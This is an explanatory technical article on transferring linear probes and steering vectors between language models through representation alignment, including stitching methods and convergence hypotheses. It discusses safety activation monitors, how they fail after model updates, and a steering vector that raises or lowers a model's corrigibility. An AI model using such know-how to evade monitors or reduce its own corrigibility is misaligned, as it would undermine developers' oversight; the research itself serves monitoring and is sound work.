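# Transferring probes and steering vectors from weaker to stronger models through representation alignment

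## Concept directions and the reason to move them between models

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next word. Researchers can record the numbers at any point in this process. Many properties of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive, correspond roughly to directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers can use such a concept direction as a *probe* to detect the property, or as a *steering vector* to change what the model writes. A direction is specific to the model it came from, so using it in another model requires a correspondence between the two models' internal spaces, which researchers call representation alignment. The case of most interest is moving a direction from a weaker model to a stronger one.

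### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes an update for every token, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to that token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

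An *activation*, or hidden state, written h, is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Its length is the model's width, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so it computes 32 activations of 4,096 numbers each for every token. Most probes and steering vectors act on the residual stream.

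### Detecting a concept

A linear probe is a vector w of the same length as h. Its score is the dot product

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d,

usually with a constant added. To train one, a researcher collects texts with yes-or-no labels, runs them through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits w (typically by logistic regression) so that texts with the property score high and the others low. The researcher also has to decide which token to use. Some take the activation at the last token of the prompt, while others average the scores over all tokens.

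The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three false scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The true statement therefore scores higher in seven of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. Some papers report AUROC as a percentage.

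AUROC measures only ranking, but a deployed monitor also needs a threshold, and performance at that threshold can drop even when AUROC changes little. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes and retested them after the underlying model changed. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

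### Changing behaviour

A steering vector v also has the length of h, but here the researcher adds it to the activation while the model runs:

h → h + a·v,

where the number a sets the strength. A negative a pushes the other way. The model's weights stay as they are.

The most common way to compute v is to take the *mean difference*, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. For example, suppose two texts with the concept have activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (2, 2), and two texts without it have activations (0, 3) and (−2, 1), with mean (−1, 2). The mean difference is (3, 0). The second coordinate varies between texts for reasons unrelated to the concept, and it cancels in the subtraction.

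The cancellation works best when the contrasting texts differ in little else. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of prompts that were identical except for the final answer letter in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. In one pair, the developers ask the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One prompt ends with the letter for yes and the other with the letter for no, and the researchers recorded the activation at that letter. They averaged the difference over many such pairs to get a vector for corrigibility, a model's readiness to accept correction by its developers. On 50 held-out questions, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. The method had much less effect on sycophancy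 (telling users what they want to hear). The average probability of the sycophantic answer went from 0.63 to 0.60 when the vector was added and to 0.56 when it was subtracted. Multiplying the vector by a large number also degraded the model's text.

### Why a direction cannot be copied

The *source model is* the model in which a researcher finds a direction, and the *target model* is the one that receives it. The most obvious obstacle to moving a direction is that models differ in width. Qwen2.5-3B has a width of 2,048 and Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, and the dot product of two vectors with different lengths is undefined. Models also differ in depth, so layer 14 of a 32-layer model has no obvious counterpart in a 48-layer model. The scale of activations varies too. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how much activations vary among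 texts of the same class. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a steering strength tuned on the Llama model would be meaningless in the Gemma model.

Even when two models have the same width, depth and scale, copying a direction from one to the other fails, because nothing determines which axis represents which concept. Suppose model A has two-dimensional activations (x, y), where x is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and y is 1 for formal writing and −1 for informal. The probe w = (1, 0) picks out x and separates the reviews perfectly. Model B makes the same distinctions, but its activations are rotated by 90 degrees relative to A's, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

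| Review | Activation in A | Score of w in A | Activation in B | Score of w in B | Score of turned probe (0, 1) in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, formal | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Positive, informal | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, formal | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Negative, informal | (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

In B, the copied probe gives one positive review a 1 and the other a −1, and it does the same with the negative reviews. Of the four positive-negative pairs, it ranks one correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties two, for an AUROC of 0.5. The probe now perfectly separates informal reviews from formal ones. Model B still encodes sentiment, and the probe detects it again once rotated by the same 90 degrees. Steering vectors have the same problem. In A, adding (2, 0) turns a negative formal review into a positive formal one, but in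 B it turns the same review into a negative informal one.

The example is less artificial than it looks, because the residual stream of a real transformer can be rotated without changing the model's output, as Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT*. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, meaning one that preserves lengths and angles, so QQᵀ is the identity. Multiplying the embeddings by Q turns every activation X into XQ. If each layer's input weights W are also multiplied by Qᵀ, the layer computes XQQᵀW, which equals the original XW. Multiplying the layer's output weights by Q returns the result to the rotated space, and a final Qᵀ before the prediction step undoes the rotation. The rotated model makes the same predictions even though nearly all its activations have changed. The proof covers transformers that only rescale the stream between layers (RMSNorm). The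 older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to fold that step into the neighbouring weights.

The architecture therefore leaves the choice of axes open, but training apparently constrains it somewhat. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates carry special significance and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Even so, a direct test suggests that separately trained models do not end up with similar axes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The probes predicted either which option the model would pick on a trivia question or which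 option was right. The copied probes had an average AUROC of 48.0%, compared with 96.6% for probes used on their original models. After alignment, the average between the two models was 94.0%.

That last figure does not follow from the rotation argument, which shows only that models can behave identically while using arbitrary coordinates. Two models with different training need not be related by a rotation or any other simple map, so whether they are has to be tested empirically.

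### The supervision problem

The most ambitious reason to move a probe from a weaker model to a stronger one is that the stronger model may produce work nobody can check. Training a detector requires labels from people who can tell which answer is right. They usually can on tasks within a weak model's reach, such as judging whether a statement is true or a short program is safe. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a million lines of extremely complicated code that human reviewers could not reliably judge for safety or for whether it does what the user intended. The aim is therefore to train the detector on the weak model, where people can check the answers, and then transfer it to the stronger one.

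Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on a weak model's answers, errors included, and the strong model generally outperformed the weak one. This training changes the strong model's weights to fit the weak model's judgements, so the strong model may learn to imitate the weak model's mistakes. Transferring a probe moves only a vector and leaves the strong model's weights fixed. The labels for training the probe can come from people, and the alignment can use unlabelled texts. But the method depends on the strong model representing the concept along a direction that the alignment can find.

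If people can label a set of easy texts, they can run the strong model on those texts and train a probe on its own activations, without using the weak model. This seems sufficient for labels that describe the text, such as whether a sentence is true or a review is positive, so the reason to transfer a probe must then be cost or access. The case for transfer is stronger when the label describes what the model did, because a better model may produce too few failures to learn from. Bakker and Louizos ran into this problem in testing, where only 1.0–4.8% of three newer models' replies to one collection of prompts were unsafe. With either approach, the probe must also generalize from the easy examples that people labelled to the hard ones that they could not. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization, and aligning the two models' representation spaces does not by itself achieve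 it.

### Monitors in use, and what it costs to rebuild them

Other motives are more ordinary and already apply. One is the low cost of monitoring with probes. The model computes its activations anyway, so a monitor adds only the cost of the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the deployment of such probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probe the team selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same requests, and had a weighted error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Flash. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at six orders of magnitude for a different task.

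Running a probe takes little compute, but developing a good one takes a lot of work. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts to curate and label prompts, trained each design from 100 random starting points, and tested it on kinds of input absent from its training data. A simple linear probe that averages over tokens missed 99% of the attacks placed inside very long prompts. When a new model replaces the old one, developers can reuse the labelled prompts, but they still have to record activations, choose a layer, fit the probe and validate it. If the labels concern a model's own replies, they need new labels as well. Bakker and Louizos also consider restricted access, where someone develops a monitor on an open model with public data and then applies it to a private model whose data must stay on site.

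The saving is smaller for steering vectors, at least at modest scale. Panickssery and colleagues computed one in less than five minutes on a single GPU.

Updating a model can be enough to break its probes. Duan tested frozen probes for four safety-related properties on two open models, across 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, compared with 43–54% for fine-tuning with small add-on weight matrices (the LoRA family of methods). Probes for private information degraded most. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present but its direction had changed. Realigning the activations without any labels repaired all 111 failures in the subset of combinations where Duan tried it. This is the mildest form of the transfer problem,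 since the source and target models have the same width and depth and share most of their training history.

For models that share less, there are three main kinds of alignment. A *learned map* is a function, usually a matrix plus an offset, that turns the source model's activations into the target's. Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs on neutral sentences that both models had processed. With *anchors*, both models process a fixed set of reference texts, and each activation's new coordinates are its similarities or angles to the anchors' activations, so one probe can serve both models. *Translation without paired data* matches the two spaces using only their shape. There is some sign that the shape is informative. When Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which, they recovered 20.7% of the matches from the distances between anchors alone, against 0.16% by chance.

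## Why a simple map between two models might exist

A matrix plus an offset may be enough to turn one model's activations into another's. Support for this idea ranges from a trend measured across many models to a theorem about models with identical outputs. Each relies on assumptions that a weak and a strong model may not meet, so such a map is not guaranteed to exist.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

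Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow larger and train on more varied data, even if one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Training data are like the shadows, and the common representation would be a statistical model of the reality behind them. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: fewer representations work for every task as the number of tasks grows, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions.

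They also work out an idealized case. Suppose a model learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best vectors f(a) and f(b) for two observations satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant,

where the ratio is how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If images and sentences were both perfect one-to-one records of the same events, this ratio would be the same for both. A vision model and a language model would then have the same dot products, apart from the constant. Dot products determine lengths and angles, so once each set of vectors is centred on its mean, a rotation or reflection would turn one set into the other.

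Real captions leave out most of what is in an image, and models differ in capacity. Huh and colleagues expect the poorer representation to match the richer one only up to a limit, set by how much information the inputs share and by each model's capacity. This limit applies when the source model is weak and the target is strong.

To compare real models of different widths, they used nearest neighbours. For each of n items, they found the k items with the most similar activations in model A, did the same in model B, and counted the overlap:

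score = average over items of (number of shared neighbours) / k.

If the three nearest neighbours of a text are B, C and D in one model and C, D and E in the other, that text scores 2/3. With k neighbours and n texts, unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average. Using k = 10, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 images and found that the models that solved more benchmark tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, using the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and the maximum is 1. They left open whether 0.16 means strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment.

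### What later measurements changed

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Many similarity measures give unrelated activations a positive score, which rises with the width of the models relative to the number of samples. Taking the best pair of layers adds a second bias, because deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the order of the items in one model's activations so that they no longer matched the other model's. They repeated the whole procedure many times, including the choice of layers, and counted only similarity above a threshold that the shuffled data rarely reached.

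They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models' representations are increasingly alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

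That conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

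*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions the neighbour result too. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the nearest 1%, and two models may agree on them only because the collection contains nothing closer. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million images and captions, the neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the collection, so the two models agree on broad categories but not on fine detail. The link between ability and alignment also weakened in recent language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted their alignment worse than a flat average did.

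Most of this criticism concerns images and text. Moving a probe between language models is easier because both models process the same text. Koepke and colleagues included same-modality pairs as a control, such as the 3-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA. Across these pairs, which included both language-language and vision-vision pairs, overlap remained between 0.35 and 0.62 even with millions of items. In another test, six language models from different families were given captions of images from the same category, and their similarity rankings of the captions were almost identical, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

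Even so, none of these scores directly measures whether a linear map exists. Neighbour overlap and CKA ignore rotations and uniform scaling, but a linear map can also stretch one axis more than another, which can change which points are nearest to each other. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of the first is (1, 0), but after a fivefold stretch of the horizontal axis it is (0, 2). A linear map can therefore exist even when the score is low. A high score does not guarantee one either, because points along a line and points along an arc can have the same neighbours, although no linear map bends the line into the arc. A measure called SVCCA does allow for linear maps, but its trend also disappeared after the correction by Gröger and colleagues, though that result is again for images and text.

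### Two projections of one feature space

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) claim in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that if two models use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and train on the same data, an affine map should approximately turn the activations at some layer of one model into those at some layer of the other.

Their argument begins with the idea that an activation is a sum of feature vectors. Each feature, such as "mentions a dog", has its own vector, and a text x activates a few features with various strengths. Let c(x) be the list of strengths, and let the rows of a matrix W_U be the feature vectors in a universal space with more dimensions than either model. In that space, the text has the vector

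u(x) = W_Uᵀ c(x).

Each model stores a compressed version of u, so that the source activation h_S and the target activation h_T are

h_S(x) = P_Sᵀ u(x) + b_S,

h_T(x) = P_Tᵀ u(x) + b_T.

To get from the source to the target, one undoes the source's compression and applies the target's. The matrix P_Sᵀ has no ordinary inverse because it reduces the number of dimensions. Its pseudoinverse (P_Sᵀ)⁺ instead gives the shortest u consistent with the source activation. The result is

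h_T(x) = A h_S(x) + p, with A = P_Tᵀ (P_Sᵀ)⁺ and p = b_T − A b_S.

Bello and colleagues write this as an equality, but it is exact only if the target uses nothing that the source's compression discarded. Suppose u has three coordinates, for sentiment s, formality f and irony i. The source stores (s, f) and the target stores (s + f, i). The pseudoinverse turns (s, f) into (s, f, 0), and the target's compression turns that into (s + f, 0). A sentiment direction found in the source still has the right effect in the target. But no direction in the source maps to irony, because the source never stored it.

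The derivation also assumes that both models activate the same features with the same strength, so that one c(x) serves for both. This assumption is the most likely to fail between a weak and a strong model. A stronger model is better partly because it detects things the weaker one misses, such as the faulty step in a proof, and on those texts the two models' feature strengths differ. Even if both models had every feature, the target might multiply the strength of each by a different constant. A single matrix generally could not correct for this, because there are more features than dimensions and their vectors overlap.

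Bello and colleagues acknowledge that the map requires similar active features, so they pair layers at similar relative depths. They transferred steering vectors from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one, with largely positive results. They leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

Bello and colleagues' direct check of the shared feature space is less convincing. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, each with its own vector. They took 16,384 feature vectors from each of the two Gemma models and fitted a matrix to turn the larger model's vectors into the smaller model's. The overall error (the square root of the summed squared errors) was about 114, far below that for random matrices, and they regard this as strong evidence. But the fit pairs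 features by their number in each autoencoder, and separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily.

The size of the error is also unimpressive. If the feature vectors have length 1, as is common, their total squared length is 16,384. Even if the two lists were unrelated, a fit using the larger model's 3,584 coordinates would account for about 3,584 of that total, leaving an error of √12,800, or about 113. The random matrices may have produced larger errors simply because their entries were larger.

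### Models with identical outputs

For one special case there is a proof. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give identical outputs. At the last layer, a language model multiplies its activation h(x), of length d, by an output matrix U with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product U h(x) lists the score of every possible next token. Let the second model have activations h′(x) of the same length and an output matrix U′. The theorem assumes that

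- the scores are equal, U h(x) = U′ h′(x), for every input x in some set,
- both output matrices have rank d, so that each maps different activations to different scores,
- the first model's activations on that set span all d dimensions.

Then there is exactly one matrix B with h′(x) = B h(x) for every input in the set, and B is invertible.

The proof uses a left inverse of U′, written U′⁺, which exists because U′ has rank d and satisfies U′⁺U′ = I. Multiplying both sides of the score equation on the left by U′⁺ gives h′(x) = U′⁺U h(x), so B = U′⁺U. Substituting this into the score equation gives U h(x) = U′B h(x) for every input. Since the vectors h(x) span the whole space, U = U′B. Because U has rank d, the d-by-d matrix B must also have rank d and is therefore invertible. The spanning condition also makes B unique. If the output layer has a bias, the same argument gives an affine map.

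An earlier form of the theorem appears in work by Roeder and colleagues. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends that work to models of different widths. In the extended version, a linear map relates only the parts of the activations that affect the output, and the remaining parts can differ in any way.

The proof does not cover middle layers, where most probes and steering vectors act. It assumes the output matrix is the only step between the activation and the scores, but a middle layer has many nonlinear steps after it. One model could store a number z at its tenth layer while another stores z³ and takes the cube root later. Their outputs could be identical, yet no affine map would turn z into z³. Lee and Kondor expect that middle layers may obey only weaker or approximate versions of the rule.

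The theorem also does not cover models of unequal ability, since a stronger model gives different outputs. If we restrict the set to easy inputs on which the two models agree, and those inputs still span the space, the theorem gives a matrix B with U = U′B. But on any input where the models' scores differ, U′h′(x) is not equal to U h(x), which is U′B h(x), so h′(x) cannot equal B h(x) and the map is wrong. A particular probe might still work on such an input if the error does not change the probe's score, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

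Nearly identical outputs don't guarantee a linear map between two models' activations either, at least when the difference in outputs is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure for probability distributions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models whose KL divergence is as small as one likes, but no linear map relates their activations. In each model, activations form clusters, and each cluster points towards the output vector of the token it predicts. The second model has the same clusters and output vectors in a different arrangement. As the output vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same tokens and the divergence shrinks to zero, but the arrangements remain different. The paper also reports image classifiers that perform similarly well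 but have dissimilar activations. In its experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar activations.

Lee and Kondor, by contrast, prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which models with similar outputs have approximately linearly related activations. The error depends on how close the output matrix is to losing rank. The two results need not conflict, because differences among the scores of very unlikely tokens barely affect KL divergence. Lee and Kondor also moved probes between real models whose outputs are not identical, so the support for moving probes between such models is mainly experimental.

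### Similar geometry and aligned coordinates

A probe trained on one set of activations can fail on another set with the same shape, for example when model B's activations are a rotated copy of model A's. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties. Two sets of activations have *similar geometry* if the same items are neighbours in both. They have *aligned coordinates* if the same directions also encode the same information, so that a probe trained on one set works on the other without refitting.

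Doshi and colleagues studied both in small transformers trained on artificial languages. A grammar starts from a single abstract symbol and replaces every symbol with two others at each of four levels to produce a 16-token sentence. Two languages share the rules at the upper levels but differ in their lower rules and vocabularies, so a sentence and its translation have the same abstract structure but different words. The researchers could vary how many levels the languages shared.

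The shared upper levels were enough to produce similar geometry. Sentences and their translations had similar neighbours in the middle layers, and less similar ones near the input and output. Doshi and colleagues explain this by arguing that the best possible way to predict the next token is to work up from the words to the abstract symbols and then back down to a word. The two languages share the abstract symbols, which the network represents in its middle layers. The similarity grew with the amount of training data and the number of shared levels. It also appeared between two models trained separately, one on each language.

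Aligning the coordinates also required training data that mixed the two languages. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect a shared abstract symbol from activations on one language, then applied it unchanged to the other. When the training data kept the languages apart, the geometry became similar, but the probe did not transfer well however much data the model had seen. The probe did transfer once the data included enough mixed sentences, in which parts of a sentence in one language had been swapped for their counterparts in the other. If ε is the probability of swapping each part, the number of training sentences needed was proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε doubled the data required. Only the mixed parts show features of both languages together, so the amount of evidence linking the languages in P training sentences is proportional to εP.

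The probe test involved two languages inside one model, where both can use the same coordinates. Two separately trained models have no common coordinates, so the signal linking them has to come after training, for example from shared reference texts like those of Bakker and Louizos. The 1/ε rule describes what a model learns during training, so it does not predict how many shared texts two finished models need.

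## Fitting a map between two models' activations

The direct way to test whether a linear map connects two models is to fit one. *Model stitching* joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trainable function, called the stitch. The method began in computer vision as a way to compare what networks had learned. In language models, a good stitch can also be used to transfer a concept direction from one model to the other.

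### Stitched image networks

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers. Lenc and Vedaldi cut AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, after one of its five convolutional layers and replaced everything below the cut with the same layers of another network. Without a stitching layer, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of test images. They then inserted a linear stitching layer and trained it on labelled images while keeping both halves frozen. When the other network had been trained on the same dataset as AlexNet, the hybrid's error was 43% with a cut after the first layer, which matched AlexNet's own error, and 50% with a cut after the fifth. When the other network had been trained to recognize places, the error with a cut after the fifth layer was 65%. Lenc and Vedaldi took this as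 a sign that early layers are generic and later ones are more specific to a task.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defined the stitching penalty as the hybrid's error minus the error of the network that supplied its upper layers. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. Lower layers from a network that was wider, or trained longer or on more data, could improve a weaker network, making the penalty negative. To check that the stitch itself was not responsible for the low penalties, Bansal and colleagues also stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially for late cuts. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reported that a single affine layer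 matched networks with different starting weights surprisingly well.

### The recipe for language models

For language models, fitting a stitch usually takes no labels. The steps are:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models.
2. Choose a layer in each model and record its activations. Each token gives a pair (sᵢ, tᵢ), where sᵢ comes from the source and tᵢ from the target.
3. Find the matrix A and offset p that bring A sᵢ + p as close as possible to tᵢ on average.
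4. Test the map on new texts.

The third step minimizes

Σ |A sᵢ + p − tᵢ|² + λ |A|²,

where |A|² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares, and a positive λ gives ridge regression, which penalizes large entries. The solution has a closed form. For any A, the best offset is the one that makes the average error zero, so p = t̄ − A s̄, where s̄ and t̄ are the mean activations. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives A (C_ss + λI) = C_ts, and therefore

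A = C_ts (C_ss + λI)⁻¹,

with C_ss = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ and C_ts = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ.

For the four reviews in the first section, model A's activations were (±1, ±1), and wherever model A had (x, y), model B had (−y, x). So C_ss is 4 times the identity, and C_ts is 4 times the rotation matrix that maps (x, y) to (−y, x). With λ = 0, the formula returns exactly that rotation, without using the reviews' positive or negative labels. With λ = 1, it returns the rotation multiplied by 4/5, because the penalty shrinks the map.

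The penalty matters when data are scarce. Each target coordinate has its own regression with one coefficient per source coordinate, so a source of width 4,096 requires 4,096 coefficients per target coordinate. With fewer than 4,096 training pairs, C_ss has no inverse, and infinitely many maps fit the pairs perfectly. Lenc and Vedaldi had this problem when they used 1,000 training images to fit a map with about a million coefficients, which predicted how rotating or rescaling an image changes its features. Ordinary least squares overfitted badly, and ridge regression did much better. Allowing only five nonzero coefficients per output did better still, but that map was close to a reshuffling of coordinates. We shouldn't expect the same between two language models, because their axes are arbitrary.

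Two checks on new texts are common. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the map's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing t̄. It is 0 for a perfect map and 1 for a map that does no better than that guess. A few directions with very large variance can dominate this number, so a map may score well and still lose a concept that varies little. The second check puts the mapped activation into the target model, runs the remaining layers, and measures how well the model predicts the next token.

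### Stitches between smaller and larger language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted stitches between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families: Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. They fitted two affine maps at once, an up map U from the smaller model to the larger and a down map D in the other direction. If a is the smaller model's activation on a token and b the larger model's, the loss for that token is

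|U(a) − b|² + |D(b) − a|² + α |D(U(a)) − a|² + α |U(D(b)) − b|²,

with each squared error averaged over coordinates. The first two terms are ordinary least-squares problems. The last two push each map to undo the other, and since they multiply U by D, the closed-form solution no longer applies. Chen and colleagues used gradient descent instead, with α = 1, on 180,000 samples of web text of up to 512 tokens each (128 for Gemma). They tested the maps on the next 1,000 samples.

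The results are average next-token losses, where lower is better. In the column "small to large", the smaller model processes the text up to the chosen layer, and the larger model finishes from the mapped activation. The last two columns show round trips, in which the activation goes through both maps and returns to the model it came from.

| Pair, with layers | Small alone | Large alone | Small to large | Large to small | Small to large to small | Large to small to large |
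|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (3) and 160M (4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small (6) and medium (10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B (20) and 9B (33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. Gemma's 9B model alone gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 9.4%, which falls to 3.8% with activations from the 2B model. In the other direction the drop is smaller, from 8.0% for the 2B model alone to 6.5%.

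Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the hybrid's performance. This fits the GPT-2 pair, where the hybrid's loss of 3.08 is almost exactly the small model's. In the other two pairs, however, the small-to-large hybrid does worse than either model alone, so the weaker model's limits cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the smaller model's information must also be lost or distorted in transfer, or reach the larger model in a form its upper layers cannot use.

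The round trips help separate the causes. In Gemma, mapping the 9B model's activation to the 2B model's width and back raises the loss by only 0.30, whereas starting from the 2B model raises it by 0.92. Most of the loss increase in the small-to-large hybrid is therefore not due to width alone. The nearly perfect trip from small to large and back is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss function rewards it directly and the wider space can store the smaller activation whether or not the larger model can use it.

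Chen and colleagues also used the stitches to transfer probes and steering vectors. They used the down map to convert the 160M Pythia model's activations, then applied a probe trained on the 70M model. Averaged over eight datasets, this probe was about as accurate as one trained on the 160M model. Steering vectors that change the language of a response worked well after transfer for some languages and hardly at all for others.

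### Transferring a sparse autoencoder

An affine stitch can also move a whole dictionary of features. In a sparse autoencoder, the feature strengths for an activation h are f = σ(W_e h + b_e), where σ sets weak values to zero, and the rebuilt activation is W_d f + b_d. To use the smaller model's autoencoder on the larger model, Chen and colleagues map the larger model's activation down, apply the autoencoder, and map the result back up. If the down map is D h + d and the up map U h + u, the three steps combine into a single new autoencoder:

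f = σ(W_e D h + W_e d + b_e), rebuilt activation = U W_d f + U b_d + u.

Vectors that detect features, including probes, pass through the down map, and vectors that write features, including steering vectors, pass through the up map.

Without further training, the transferred autoencoders left much more variance unexplained than the originals. The unexplained share rose from 0.21 for the original on Gemma 2B to 0.42 for the transferred one on Gemma 9B, from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia, and from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2. The transferred autoencoders worked better as a starting point for training. On the larger Pythia model, an autoencoder that started from the transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one that started from random weights, even counting the computation used for the stitch.

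The stitch saves computation only if the smaller model already has an autoencoder. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full autoencoder training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for the smaller Pythia model and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the larger. The stitch takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵, or about 1% of the larger model's run. Training the smaller autoencoder only to speed up the larger one would therefore take more computation than it saves. The estimates also leave out the computation needed to run the models and collect activations. Finally, the approximate curves that Chen and colleagues fitted to error against computation fall faster for random starting weights, so the advantage of starting from transferred weights shrinks in longer runs.

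### Structural and semantic features

For probes, it matters more which features survive the transfer than how large the average error is. To find out which features survive, Chen and colleagues took sentences from a text collection and had a language model rewrite each one five times, replacing the content words but keeping the grammar and punctuation. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features active in all six versions, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, as *structural*, and all others, such as one that responds to food, as *semantic*.

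They then measured how well each feature kept its role. For every token, they multiplied the feature's strength by its direct effect on the score of the token that actually came next, then correlated this product between the smaller and larger models. Structural features had fairly high correlations throughout. Semantic features split into a group that transferred well and a group that hardly transferred.

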